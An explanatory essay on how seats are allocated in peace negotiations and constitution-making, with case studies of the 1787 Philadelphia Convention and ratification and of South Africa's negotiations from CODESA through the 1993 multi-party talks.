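# Who is invited to the table in peace negotiations and constitution-making

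## How seats at a founding negotiation are given out

Countries that end a civil war by agreement, or replace their constitution, usually do so through talks among a limited number of parties. Before the talks can start, a person or body called the convener must decide who gets a seat, meaning the right to take part directly in the body that negotiates or drafts. Mediators and political scientists treat this choice as a problem in its own right because those with seats write the terms that everyone else must accept or resist.

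On 5 and 6 March 1993, South Africa's white-minority government and the African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement, met other parties outside Johannesburg to plan how to restart constitutional talks that had collapsed the year before. Cyril Ramaphosa, in his *Address by the Secretary General of the African National Congress*, welcomed the breadth of the gathering "even though we disagree with many of them on so many issues". Some of that disagreement was about whether to hold such talks at all. The Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), a more radical rival of the ANC, had failed that same week to agree with the government on suspending its armed struggle, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Broad Swath of S. Africans Meets on Nation's Future*. In its statement to the conference, the PAC repeated that "all forms of struggles" would go on until an all-party transitional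 authority was in place. The Conservative Party, which wanted a separate state for Afrikaners, told the other delegates not to expect it to cooperate in its own destruction.

The organisers invited the hostile parties too. Each party was to invite one other, according to South African History Online, a history website, and the invitations reached the PAC, the far-left Azanian People's Organisation (AZAPO), the Conservatives and three more groups on the Afrikaner right. *5 March 1993*, on the same website, records that twenty-six parties took part, including the PAC and the Conservatives for the first time, while AZAPO and several of the Afrikaner groups refused. Joe Slovo of the Communist Party, an ally of the ANC, wanted as broad a consensus as possible, but he told the delegates that if some of them tried to hold the process hostage, the others must go on "with or without them".

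### Who does the choosing

Opinio Juris' *Options for a Peace Settlement for Ukraine* (2022) finds no rule of international law that directly regulates whom a convener must invite, only general rules that bear on the question: the self-determination of peoples, the right to take part in public affairs and the ban on discrimination. In practice, whoever has the standing or the force to draw up the list of invitees does so.

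The incumbent government often convenes the talks. It controls the venue, the police and the budget, but it is also a party to the dispute. When President F. W. de Klerk called a conference on political violence in 1991, the ANC objected to his calling it alone because it blamed his security forces for much of the killing. The ANC dropped its objection only once the conference had become a step towards a more inclusive one, which church and business leaders then organised. Eloff (2015), who ran the administration of the 1993 talks, describes these events in *The importance of process in the South African peace and constitutional negotiations*. By 1993 the parties had learned from this dispute, and they resolved at the planning conference that neither the government nor any single party would preside over the process alone.

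An occupying power can also convene the negotiations, as the United States did in Iraq after 2003. It can seat exiles or minorities whom stronger domestic rivals would have excluded, but everyone at the table has to guess how much influence those groups will keep once the occupier leaves.

Outside mediators consider both whether an actor's participation would raise the chance of a sustainable settlement and whether it would be consistent with their own values and those of their sponsors (Lanz, *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, 2011). Both considerations favoured excluding the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadzic and Ratko Mladic from the 1995 Dayton talks that ended the Bosnian war. An international tribunal had indicted them, and the American mediator, Richard Holbrooke, could work through the government in Belgrade, which had leverage over them. The choice is harder when peace depends on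 an armed group whose participation would conflict with the mediator's values. Sometimes the law adds to the difficulty. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a statute under which even training or advising a listed terrorist organisation can be a crime.

An election takes the choice of who gets a seat away from whoever holds power. It also tests claims of support that nobody can otherwise check. The South African government wanted a forum open to organisations with "proven support", and the Afrikaner Freedom Foundation, a small separatist group, wrote to ask for a seat on that ground. It had to admit that no election or referendum had ever tested its following, so it cited its publications, its contacts with embassies and the thousands of Afrikaners who visited its settlement at Orania each year. Slovo thought an election was the obvious remedy, since it would show every party "whom we represent,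 and whether we count for anything at all". But before an election can be held, unelected people have to agree on the franchise, the date and the powers of the elected body.

The remaining method is the one used in 1993, in which the parties invite one another. No single party controls the list, which is a great advantage when the parties distrust each other, but they tend to sponsor their allies. Paffenholz (2014), in *Broadening participation in peace processes*, a guide for mediators, warns against leaving the selection to the belligerents and suggests that they and the mediation team each nominate an equal number. Selection can still be biased when outsiders choose. *Can Inclusive Peace Processes Work?* (2015), her later comparison of 40 negotiations, found a tendency to invite either groups close to the parties or people already in favour of peace. In Guatemala, the landowners' association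 was not part of an otherwise highly representative assembly, and later joined the political establishment in lobbying against the peace agreement's implementation.

### Seats, lesser places and empty chairs

A seat is the fullest of several ways to take part in a negotiation. Paffenholz lists nine, from direct representation to street demonstrations, and the main ones in between give participants different powers. Observers sit in the room but have no say in the decision. At the 2003 Liberian talks, they worked with groups outside to put public pressure on the negotiators. Groups that the negotiators only consult depend on someone to carry their views to the table. Voters at ratification, the later step that brings a text into force, can reject the text but not change it. Colombia's voters did reject one in 2016, and Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, cites that referendum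 as a case where a successful negotiation was undone by people who had little confidence in what it offered them.

A seat does not always bring influence, and groups without one can still shape the outcome. Paffenholz reports that Nepal's Constituent Assembly was the most representative body of its kind in Asia by gender, caste and minority, but that the established parties made the decisions. In the Somali process of 2001, women had a quota in all six reconciliation committees, but a leadership group of male clan elders had to approve every committee decision. In Kenya in 2008, three civil society forums without a seat got most of their demands into the agreements by giving the negotiators short, concrete papers and lobbying hard.

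The newcomers to South Africa's talks in 1993 had reason to worry about this, because earlier rounds had already produced agreements. A draft resolution of the Multi-Party Negotiations Planning Conference (1993) left open how to accommodate the newcomers' views on those agreements. The Labour Party wanted the agreements to bind everyone, while the government of the Ciskei, one of the black "homelands" set up under apartheid, held that no party was bound by them. The decision rule of "sufficient consensus" mattered at least as much, because it allowed talks to move on over a small party's objection once the ANC and the government agreed.

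A group may be absent from a negotiation because the convener or the other parties excluded it, or because it boycotted the talks, refusing a seat it could have had, as AZAPO did in 1993. The difference matters when explaining why a settlement later failed. A convener can undo an exclusion by inviting the group, but a boycotting group may have stayed away because it already meant to fight, in which case its absence did not cause the fighting.

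An exclusion can lead to a boycott, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In December 1991 Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the leader of the Inkatha Freedom Party, boycotted the first round of constitutional talks because the organisers had not invited the Zulu king, although Inkatha itself attended, according to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to CODESA 1*. Entry conditions, which a group must meet before it may join the talks, make the distinction harder still. In 1993 Inkatha demanded that the ANC's armed wing disband before negotiations resumed. Had the conference agreed, the ANC would have had to disarm alone or stay out, and its absence could have been called either an exclusion or a boycott.

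### Spoilers, and two opposed expectations

The usual fear about people outside the negotiations is that they will turn to violence. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Stedman called such people spoilers. He defined them as leaders or parties who believe that a negotiated peace "threatens their power, worldview, and interests" and who "use violence to undermine attempts to achieve it". A party that opposes the settlement only at the polls is therefore not a spoiler, and neither is a militia that fights where there is no peace process.

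Stedman (2000) separated outside spoilers, who are excluded or exclude themselves, from inside spoilers, who sign an agreement and then fail to carry it out. For example, the Angolan rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost the election that followed and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died. Stedman also sorted spoilers by aim. Limited spoilers want something specific, such as a share of power or safety for their followers, and a settlement can sometimes accommodate them. Total spoilers want all power and will not change their minds, so any commitment they make is tactical. Greedy spoilers want more or less depending on how much they stand to lose.

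The typology is useful to a convener only if the convener correctly identifies a group's type before deciding whether to invite it. A group with limited aims may talk like a total spoiler while it bargains. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* summarises an article which argues that imposed or badly conceived peace processes can themselves encourage spoiling, and that governments can be spoilers too.

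Two opposed expectations follow from this. One is that excluded groups will wreck the deal. Groups with a stake in the terms have less reason to attack them, and their followers are more likely to accept concessions that their own leaders helped to make. The other expectation is that more parties make a deal harder to reach. Lanz collects the reasons from negotiation theory and from David Cunningham's statistical work on civil wars. Each added party narrows the range of terms that everyone can accept. It also becomes harder to know what each party would settle for, alliances shift, and some parties hold out for a better offer later. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT 2021) adds that including too many parties may in the worst case produce no agreement at all, which also delays the hoped-for democracy.

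People have cited Rwanda as evidence both for and against broad inclusion. The Arusha talks of 1993 gave a large share of a transitional government to moderate parties without soldiers or territory, and left out the Hutu extremists. Lanz notes that some writers call this a failure of inclusive peacemaking, because it spread power among people who could not defend the agreement. It can just as easily be read as a failure of exclusion, since the extremists foresaw their loss of power and responded with the genocide of 1994, which killed more than 800,000 people. But if they were total spoilers in Stedman's sense, a seat would probably have achieved little beyond putting them in a better position to prepare. A single case cannot settle this, and researchers have since tested both views statistically.

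The two expectations are compatible, since one concerns whether an agreement lasts and the other whether the parties reach one. A convener has to weigh the risk that an agreement will collapse against the risk that there will be no agreement.

### When a seat pays: an illustration

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a deal is worth 100 to the parties already in the room, and an armed group outside has a 50% chance of doing damage of 40. The expected loss from leaving the group out is 20. Inviting it would require concessions worth 10 and add a 5% risk that the talks produce no deal, which is an expected loss of another 5, so the total is 15. Since 15 is less than 20, the convener invites the group. If the group were weaker and had only a 5% chance of doing the same damage, the expected loss from leaving it out would fall to 2, and the convener would not invite it. With these figures,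 the convener invites the group only if its chance of doing damage is above 37.5%.

UNITA's example casts doubt on the sum's assumption that a seat removes the threat entirely. If a seat only cuts the stronger group's chance of doing damage from 50% to 25%, the benefit is 10 and the downside is still 15, so the invitation is no longer worthwhile. This is the arithmetic behind refusing total spoilers. The sum also treats the group's capacity for harm as fixed, but a group that knows seats go to the dangerous has a reason to become more dangerous. Paffenholz counts violence aimed at getting into the negotiations among the risks of keeping groups out.

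Suzanne Ghais, a mediator who compared talks in Liberia, Chad and the Philippines, found that including an armed group mattered only if it had a considerable following or sympathy in the wider community, according to the Conflict Resolution Institute's *Inclusivity and Peace Negotiations*. In the 40 negotiations that Paffenholz compared, parties and mediators who pushed for broader inclusion mostly wanted to gain legitimacy, win public support or get hardliners to acquiesce, and seldom acted on principle. Women were the exception, getting in through their own concerted effort and with help from international supporters.

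On this reasoning, seats go to those with the power to disrupt, whatever justice requires, so a militia that burned villages is invited and the villagers, who can threaten nobody, are not. That may well be the right choice if the aim is to stop the killing. But peace can last even if the constitution that came with it fails, a constitution can stay in force through renewed fighting, and either can last without being fair to the people who had no part in making it. The British Academy's *Navigating Inclusion in Peace Settlements* (2017) examined Bosnia, Burundi and Nepal, where the agreements largely ended the violence they addressed. It found that in all three, the bargain among the armed and political elites carried the causes of the conflict into the new institutions, and broader social groups had to fight for inclusion afterwards.

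## The Philadelphia Convention, 1787 to 1791

The United States Constitution is the oldest written national constitution still in force. In the summer of 1787, 55 delegates from twelve of the thirteen states drafted it in closed sessions in Philadelphia. It replaced the Articles of Confederation, which gave each state one vote in a Congress that had no power to tax. Most of the delegates wanted a stronger central government, and many opponents of one had stayed home.

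### Who called the meeting, and who came

By 1786 members of Congress broadly agreed that Congress needed more power but disagreed about whether to propose amendments themselves or leave that to a convention of the states. They chose to draft the amendments themselves. That September, commissioners from five states, who had met at Annapolis to discuss trade, asked all the states to send delegates to Philadelphia the following May. In Congress, the Massachusetts delegates and some others blocked approval of this request, arguing that amendments had to originate there.

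Virginia, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Delaware and Georgia had all gone ahead anyway by 10 February 1787, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to the Actions of the States in Calling for a Convention*. Even George Washington, who favoured the convention, admitted that "in strict propriety" it might not be legal. Congress gave way on 21 February, but its resolution, printed in the Center's *Confederation Congress Calls the Constitutional Convention, 21 February 1787*, limited the meeting to "the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation".

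The convention therefore had two conveners with different purposes. The Annapolis commissioners had asked for whatever would make the federal government "adequate to the exigencies of the Union", and delegates who wanted a new system could cite that wording. Congress could not hold them to its narrower mandate.

The state legislatures chose 74 men, of whom fourteen refused or resigned and five never attended. Patrick Henry and Richard Henry Lee of Virginia and Willie Jones of North Carolina refused and later opposed the Constitution. Charles Carroll of Maryland also declined but later supported it. The political scientist William Riker counted only six Anti-Federalists, as the Constitution's opponents came to be called, among the 55 who attended. Carlsen (2012) uses that count in *The Impact of Institutional Design on Deliberative Assemblies* and notes that more than six others had declined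 to take part.

Two of the six, Robert Yates and John Lansing of New York, left on 10 July. In December they told their governor, in *Reasons of Dissent from the Proposed Constitution*, that they had faced a choice between exceeding their powers and opposing their colleagues. They had not returned because they thought further attendance would be "fruitless and unavailing". New York required at least two delegates to cast its vote, so Alexander Hamilton, its remaining delegate and a strong supporter of central power, could speak but not vote.

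Rhode Island sent no delegates, and its legislature explained why in a letter of 15 September 1787, two days before the convention ended. The letter appears in the Center's *Rhode Island's Reasons for Refusing to Appoint Delegates*. The legislators argued that they could not appoint men to alter a constitution, because only "the People at large" could do that. Since the state's freemen elected its members of Congress, they thought it absurd for the legislature to pick delegates to a body that might abolish Congress. They also quoted Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation, which required Congress and every state legislature to agree to any change. If the states broke that compact, they feared, "we must all be lost in a Common ruin".

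This was a respectable argument. John Jay, who badly wanted a stronger government, had also doubted that state legislatures had authority to change constitutions, and had suggested that the people elect conventions to choose the delegates. The Rhode Island legislators had another motive they left out of the letter. The party in power had issued large amounts of paper money in 1786, and a stronger central government was likely to stop that.

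Rhode Island, Henry and Jones all boycotted the convention, and so left the drafting to their opponents.

### The vote of 16 July

Each state had one vote at the convention, decided by a majority of its delegates. A motion passed if more states voted yes than no, so a tie defeated it. Before the convention opened, some Pennsylvania delegates had wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote. The Virginians talked them out of it because they expected a damaging quarrel and thought the small states would give up their equality later. This was a serious miscalculation, since the small states used their equal votes in the convention to win equal votes in the new Senate.

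The small states proposed a House of Representatives based on population and a Senate in which every state had the same number of votes. The equal Senate lost six states to five on 11 June. On 2 July it tied five to five, with Georgia divided. The tie was partly accidental, because one of Maryland's two delegates was out of the room, which left the other free to vote yes, and two of Georgia's four were away at Congress. A committee with one member from each state then combined the small states' proposal with a rule that only the House could originate money bills. This package was later called the Great Compromise or Connecticut Compromise.

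James Madison's notes for 16 July, in Teaching American History's *CC Day 43*, record the final vote. Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland and North Carolina voted yes, while Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia voted no. Massachusetts split two to two, so its vote did not count. Rhode Island, New York and New Hampshire were absent.

We can only guess how the absent states would have voted, but New York is the easiest to guess. It supported the equal Senate on 2 July and must have done so again on 7 July, when the clause passed a preliminary vote by six to three with two divided. The National Park Service's *Vote Postponed on the Compromise* lists the states that opposed the clause or split, and New York is not among them. Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who was on the losing side on 16 July, said that New York "would probably be on the same side" as the winners. This evidence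 suggests that New York's presence would have widened the margin, although Teaching American History's *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited* gives its absence as one reason the compromise passed.

Rhode Island had defended the Articles, under which it had an equal vote, so it would probably have voted yes too. New Hampshire's vote is harder to guess. It was a small state, but its delegates, who arrived on 23 July, leaned towards a strong central government and voted with Massachusetts more often than any other two states voted together.

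| States added to those present on 16 July | Yes | No | Divided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual vote) | 5 | 4 | 1 | Passes |
| New York, voting yes | 6 | 4 | 1 | Passes |
| New Hampshire, voting no | 5 | 5 | 1 | Fails |
| New York yes, New Hampshire no | 6 | 5 | 1 | Passes |
| New York and Rhode Island yes, New Hampshire no | 7 | 5 | 1 | Passes |

New Hampshire's lateness may therefore have mattered more than the New Yorkers' walkout. The state's legislature did not choose delegates until 27 June, according to Concordia University Irvine's *Wednesday, July 11, 1787* (2020). The compromise would probably have passed even with full attendance. It was also vulnerable, since either of the two Massachusetts delegates who voted yes could have produced a five-five tie by changing his vote.

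The result depended even more on counting by states. The resolution passed that day also set the number of House seats for each state. If the states' votes had been weighted by those seats, the compromise would have lost 26 to 21, with Massachusetts's eight votes uncounted. New York's six would have made it a 27 to 26 win, so under a population rule the departure of Yates and Lansing could have decided the matter. Carlsen made a similar calculation for the tie of 2 July and found that the equal Senate would have lost 34 to 17. The seats actually add up to 36 against 22, which gives the same result. He adds that the small states might have refused to go on after such a defeat.

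North Carolina, which had voted no on 2 July, supplied the fifth yes. Pope and Treier (2011), in *Reconsidering the Great Compromise at the Federal Convention of 1787*, link the switch to the bargain over slavery, taxation and representation, and conclude from the roll calls that the state's delegates had not simply become more moderate. The bargain may be part of the explanation, but North Carolina had already switched to yes in the preliminary vote of 7 July, several days before the convention tied direct taxes to representation.

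### Who held the deciding vote

Political scientists call a delegate pivotal if his vote can change a close result. In *A Pivotal Voter from a Pivotal State* (2006), Dougherty and Heckelman estimated the delegates' positions and found that Roger Sherman of Connecticut, who had proposed the compromise in June, was pivotal because he was in the middle of his delegation and his delegation was near the middle of the states. He would have been less pivotal if the convention had counted votes by delegate instead of by state. In *A Pivotal Politician and Constitutional Design* (2006), Robertson objected that their model assumes fixed preferences and sincere votes, which is a serious limitation when the subject is a skilled negotiator.

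Carlsen extended the recount to 398 roll calls and predicted a different outcome under individual voting in only four of them. He also estimated that six more Anti-Federalists would have moved the middle delegate's position by about 0.13 on a scale roughly two units long, but would probably not have moved the middle state's position much, because most states favoured a stronger government. On these estimates, Henry's refusal made little difference to his side's voting strength, since he would have been one man in a Virginia delegation of seven or eight. The model does not account for what he might have achieved by arguing, or by walking out and telling the newspapers why.

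The compromise also changed what some states wanted. Dougherty and Hitefield (2023), in *The Effects of the Great Compromise on the Constitutional Convention of 1787*, compared votes before and after 16 July. Proposals to strengthen the national government passed about 70% of the time before and 80% after, a difference that could be due to chance. But Connecticut's support for such proposals rose from 50% to 78% and New Jersey's from 63% to 85%. The southern states moved the other way. On average, 2.7 of them backed each proposal to weaken the national government, up from 1.8. The convention also held nearly three times as many votes a day after the compromise.

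These delegates seem to have wanted a strong government more when they expected a good share of it. The comparison cannot prove that the compromise was the cause, because New York left and New Hampshire arrived at about the same time, and the later motions dealt with different questions.

### Nine states instead of thirteen

Under Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation, Rhode Island alone could have vetoed the new Constitution. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts asked in July whether all the states must let themselves be ruined if Rhode Island persisted in its opposition. The delegates responded with Article VII, which allowed the Constitution to take effect among nine states once conventions in those states had approved it. Article VII also took ratification away from the state legislatures, which stood to lose power.

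Ratification by state conventions was illegal under the rules the delegates had been sent to work under, but it was much fairer to their opponents than the Philadelphia convention had been. Voters elected the state conventions, and many critics who had missed or left Philadelphia won seats. Henry led the opposition in Virginia, while Yates and Lansing fought the Constitution in New York.

The small states ratified the Constitution quickly after winning equal representation in the Senate. Delaware and New Jersey ratified unanimously in December 1787, and Connecticut followed in January by 128 to 40. Georgia was also unanimous, though it had voted against the compromise on representation. The votes in other states were often close.

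| State convention | Date of ratification | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | 187 | 168 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June 1788 | 57 | 47 |
| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89 | 79 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30 | 27 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34 | 32 |

In New York, two delegates could have reversed the ratification vote by changing sides. Close votes like this one are the best evidence of how unrepresentative the Philadelphia Convention had been, where 39 delegates signed the text and only three who had stayed to the end refused.

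New Hampshire's convention first met in February 1788 and adjourned without approving the text. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (2024), supporters hid their alarm about the effect on the states still to vote. In June, New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify, which meant the Constitution would take effect even if Virginia and New York, whose conventions were still sitting, rejected it. Rejection would now leave them outside the union. If unanimity had still been required, the Constitution would have failed that year, because North Carolina's convention declined to ratify and Rhode Island's voters had rejected it in a referendum.

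The opponents' most popular complaint was that the Constitution contained no bill of rights. Elbridge Gerry and George Mason had asked for one in the convention's last week, and every state delegation present had voted no. In Massachusetts, supporters of the Constitution won over enough doubters by agreeing to recommend amendments along with ratification, and several later conventions did the same. Madison then steered a list of amendments through the first Congress, which sent twelve to the states in September 1789. North Carolina ratified the Constitution two months later. Ten of the amendments, now known as the Bill of Rights, took effect in December 1791.

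The Bill of Rights was a partial repair. Madison chose mostly protections for individuals, such as freedom of religion and jury trial, and left out the limits on federal taxation that many Anti-Federalists wanted more. Massachusetts, whose convention had started the practice of recommending amendments, did not finish ratifying the Bill of Rights at the time. Teaching American History's *What about the Two Amendments and Three States that Got Away?* reports that, according to a 1791 letter it quotes, the committee responsible had apparently never reported a bill.

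Rhode Island was the last of the thirteen states to ratify the Constitution, and it did so under pressure. In May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, and the state's convention ratified eleven days later by two votes. Rhode Island's boycott of the Philadelphia Convention had delayed its entry by two years but had not stopped the other states from joining.

### People who had no seat at any stage

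Anti-Federalists who missed the convention could still take part in ratification. Enslaved people, who numbered nearly 700,000 in a population of 3.9 million at the first census in 1790, had no say at either stage, although several clauses of the Constitution concerned them directly. Three-fifths of them counted towards their state's seats in the House, and therefore towards its votes for president, which increased slaveholders' power. Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and another article protected that date from amendment. People who escaped to a free state had to be returned. A ban on export taxes also protected the crops that enslaved people grew.

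No women were delegates to the Philadelphia Convention or the state ratifying conventions, and only New Jersey let women vote, if they owned enough property. The Constitution left voting qualifications to the states, and women were not guaranteed the vote by amendment until 1920.

Native nations were separate peoples who dealt with the United States by treaty. In the Treaty of Hopewell of 1785, the United States had promised the Cherokee the right to send a deputy to Congress whenever they thought fit, but nobody invited a Cherokee deputy to the convention in Philadelphia. The new Constitution gave Congress control of trade with the tribes and the power to tax, which could pay for an army. On 13 July 1787, while the convention was sitting, the old Congress set up a government for the land north of the Ohio River, where many Native nations lived.

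The small states had bargaining power because they could walk out, an option enslaved people did not have. A few delegates objected to the slavery clauses. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania spoke against slavery on 8 August, in a speech discussed in an essay from Liberty Fund, a publisher of political texts. He moved that only free inhabitants should count towards representation, and lost by ten states to one.

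### Whether the union required it

Defenders of the bargain argue that the union would not have formed without it. William Davie told the convention in July that North Carolina would never join on terms that counted slaves at less than three-fifths. In August John Rutledge of South Carolina said that the real question was whether the southern states would be parties to the Union at all. Article VII partly supports this argument, because it required nine states to ratify and only eight would have remained if all five states from Maryland southward had refused. Defenders can add that a separate southern country would have kept slavery without any northern majority to oppose it.

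But South Carolina and Georgia, the two states that pressed hardest, could not have blocked ratification by themselves, since eleven others would have remained. They also won less often than the story of northern surrender implies. *The Power of the Lower South* (Dougherty and Bakker, 2014) infers how individual delegates voted and maps them along two dimensions, state versus national power and North versus South. The two states got 35% of their motions passed, against 41% for the northern states, a gap that could be due to chance. South Carolina and Georgia usually lost on purely sectional questions. They tended to win when a question also involved the power of the national government, which brought in votes from states such as Connecticut and Pennsylvania. The absence of two northern states also helped them. Dougherty and Bakker accept that concessions may explain some important votes,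 including those in an alleged deal in which Connecticut supported the slave trade in return for easier passage of shipping laws.

The argument that concessions on slavery were necessary for union is weakest on the slave trade. A committee that included members from South Carolina and Georgia had recommended protecting the import of enslaved people until 1800. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina moved to extend this to 1808, and the convention agreed by seven states to four, with New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut in favour. If the committee's southern members had accepted 1800, the extra eight years were probably not necessary for union.

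Equal representation in the Senate also protected slavery, although the delegates had designed it for small states. Dougherty and Hitefield point out that by the early 1820s population growth had given the North the larger share of the House, but the South could still block national laws in the Senate as long as there were as many slave states as free ones. They think that if free population had decided both chambers, Congress might have kept slavery out of new states and perhaps tried to abolish it by statute. Nobody can test whether the states would have formed two separate countries instead. Even if the whole bargain was necessary to create the union, nobody had consulted the enslaved people it harmed.

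The settlement's durability depends on how it is measured. The Constitution has been in force since 1789, but peace among the states that ratified it lasted until 1861, when eleven slave states tried to leave. The civil war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The Constitution survived because the Union won, but with major changes. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865, and the Fourteenth removed the three-fifths rule in 1868.

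Those amendments came from a separate founding process that gave out seats very differently. Congress kept most of the defeated states out until they ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, a condition they could hardly refuse. It also required them to hold conventions to write new state constitutions. Black men could vote for delegates to these conventions and serve in them, so some people who had been born enslaved helped draft the law they would live under. None of this changed the states' equal representation in the Senate. Under Article V, no state can lose its equal vote there without its consent, and states with a minority of the population still hold a large majority of the seats.

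## South Africa, 1990 to 1996

South Africa's 1996 constitution completed the country's move from white minority rule to a democracy in which every adult can vote. Three bodies worked on the settlement in turn, and each allocated its seats differently.

| Body | Dates | Who had seats | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA) | December 1991 to May 1992 | 19 unelected participants | Deadlock |
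| Multi-Party Negotiating Process | April to November 1993 | 26 unelected participants | An interim constitution and binding principles |
| Constitutional Assembly | May 1994 to late 1996 | The 490 members of the new parliament | The final constitution |

In February 1990 President de Klerk legalised the ANC and other banned organisations and began releasing political prisoners. The government wanted a convention of existing parties to write a new constitution, while the ANC wanted an elected assembly. Each side preferred the method that suited it, since the governing National Party would be one of two indispensable parties in a negotiation but could expect to be a minority in any assembly that black South Africans had helped to elect.

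### Why CODESA failed

CODESA opened near Johannesburg on 20 December 1991. The Constitutional Court Trust's *The Convention for a Democratic South Africa* lists nineteen participants including the government, though some histories count nineteen organisations plus the government. Thirteen of those listed were homeland governments, parties that ran homelands, or parties from the separate chambers of parliament created under apartheid for Indian and mixed-race voters. Few of them had much of a following, so a count of delegations would have been a poor guide to what South Africans wanted.

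The PAC stayed away because it expected the government and the ANC to settle everything between themselves. The Conservative Party also boycotted the talks. One working group agreed to discuss self-determination in the hope of attracting the right wing, but this failed, according to South African History Online. Inkatha and the homeland government of Bophuthatswana attended but refused to sign the opening declaration, which committed the parties to an undivided South Africa.

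The negotiators split into five working groups of almost eighty people each. Eloff recalls that the parties presented their positions in writing and then orally, and that there was little room for compromise once the press had published them. There was no central body to test what the groups agreed. Even so, the papers of the Negotiating Forum (1993), part of the process that succeeded CODESA, show that four of the five groups completed their reports. Working Group 2, which had to decide how the final constitution would be written, did not complete its report.

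By May 1992 even this group had agreed that an elected National Assembly would write the final text, within principles that the parties had settled beforehand. They still disagreed about the majority it would need. The government wanted 75% for the main issues, including the powers of the regions. The ANC had moved up from two-thirds to 70%, but it thought 75% could amount to a "white veto", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Temporary Slowdown in S. Africa*.

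*Status of Discussions in Working Group 2 Prior to CODESA II* (Richards and Phillips, 1992) lists three sticking points besides the gap of five percentage points: a time limit, the role of the Senate, and what would happen if the assembly could not agree. One proposal would have sent a text to a referendum after a deadlock if a simple majority of the assembly supported it. Under that rule, a party with 51% of the seats could have refused to compromise, waited for the deadline and put its own draft to the voters. A special majority of 70% or 75% would therefore have protected the minority much less than it appeared to.

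The 1994 election results can show how much the percentages would have mattered. The ANC won 252 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, the National Party 82, Inkatha 43 and four smaller parties 23.

| Majority required | Seats needed | Extra seats the ANC would have needed | Where it could have found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 267 | 15 | The National Party, Inkatha, or two of the smaller parties |
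| 70% | 280 | 28 | The National Party or Inkatha |
| 75% | 300 | 48 | The National Party, or Inkatha and one smaller party |

On these figures, the National Party could not have blocked a constitution alone under any of the three rules. At 70% it would have needed Inkatha's help. At 75% it could have relied on most of the smaller parties instead. Nobody knew the results in 1992, and this calculation leaves out the extra majorities that some negotiators wanted for clauses on the regions.

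CODESA's second full session met on 15 and 16 May 1992 and ratified nothing. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa Reform Talks Stumble on Constitution* quoted Nelson Mandela, the ANC's president, telling reporters that "Nothing concrete has emerged." On 17 June, armed men from a workers' hostel killed more than forty people in the township of Boipatong. Many people suspected that the security forces had helped the attackers, and the ANC suspended the talks.

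### What changed in 1993

The government and the ANC revived the negotiations without the other parties. In September 1992, less than three weeks after soldiers in the Ciskei homeland shot dead 28 protesters, Mandela and de Klerk signed a Record of Understanding that allowed talks to resume. Slovo proposed a "sunset clause" under which the parties would share power for a fixed number of years, and the ANC adopted the policy in November. Parties that felt outmanoeuvred, among them Inkatha, the Conservatives and the governments of Bophuthatswana and Ciskei, formed the Concerned South Africans Group in October. Their complaint had some merit, since the two largest parties had agreed on much of the settlement before anyone else returned to the talks.

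The parties invited one another to the planning conference of March 1993, which had 26 participants to CODESA's nineteen. The seven additions were the PAC, the Conservatives, the smaller Afrikaner Volksunie, three delegations of traditional leaders and the KwaZulu government. Inkatha controlled the KwaZulu government, so it now had two delegations instead of one.

Women also gained a right to seats. At CODESA they had a Gender Advisory Committee, which could advise the management committee. In 1993 the Negotiating Forum's standing rules gave each party two delegates on the Negotiating Council, where most of the bargaining took place, and required one of them to be a woman. According to a summary attached to the rules, the other should be the delegation's leader, which suggests that the organisers expected the leaders to be men. The requirement to include a woman did not apply to the ten-member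 Planning Committee that steered the talks.

The other large change was that experts did the drafting. Seven technical committees, each with about six experts, turned the parties' written submissions into proposed text. Most of the experts were lawyers, and they did not represent parties, though the parties had often suggested them. If the Negotiating Council could not agree on a committee's text, it sent the text back to be redrafted. South African History Online's *Negotiating the transition* dates the decision to set up the first six committees to 30 April and the first draft of the interim constitution to 26 July. Each party liked only parts of that draft.

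Disputes that the experts could not settle went to a three-man subcommittee: Mac Maharaj of the ANC, Fanie van der Merwe of the government and Ben Ngubane of Inkatha. Eloff considers it the talks' ultimate means of breaking a deadlock. Ngubane left when Inkatha withdrew, leaving one man from the ANC and one from the government to handle the hardest disputes.

The new design deserves only part of the credit for the 1993 settlement. Eloff, who helped to run the talks, does not think that CODESA's structure caused its failure, and the outline of the settlement is already visible in Working Group 2's papers of May 1992. The talks also became more urgent after 10 April 1993, when a gunman killed Chris Hani, the leader of the Communist Party and one of the most popular figures in the ANC. The ANC responded by pressing for an early election date, and in June the Negotiating Council chose 27 April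 1994.

### Sufficient consensus

The decision rule of 1993 was a more detailed version of one that CODESA had used. The parties were to decide everything by general consensus if they could. If they could not, the standing rules allowed "sufficient consensus", which had three parts:

1. General consensus is lacking.
2. Enough of the parties nevertheless agree for the talks "to move forward".
3. Parties that disagree may formally record their objections, but will not hinder the process from going forward.

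The second part is circular, because it defines enough agreement as whatever agreement is enough to proceed. The rules set no percentage and did not name the parties whose agreement counted. They left the ruling to the discretion of the chair, a role that a panel of negotiators filled in turn. Before ruling, the chair had to give the objectors a proper chance to look for a wider agreement, for instance by adjourning for informal talks, appointing a technical committee or letting delegates consult their leaders. Any party that disagreed with the ruling could challenge it, but the challenge went to the same meeting that had just overruled the objectors, which would deal with it "as is appropriate".

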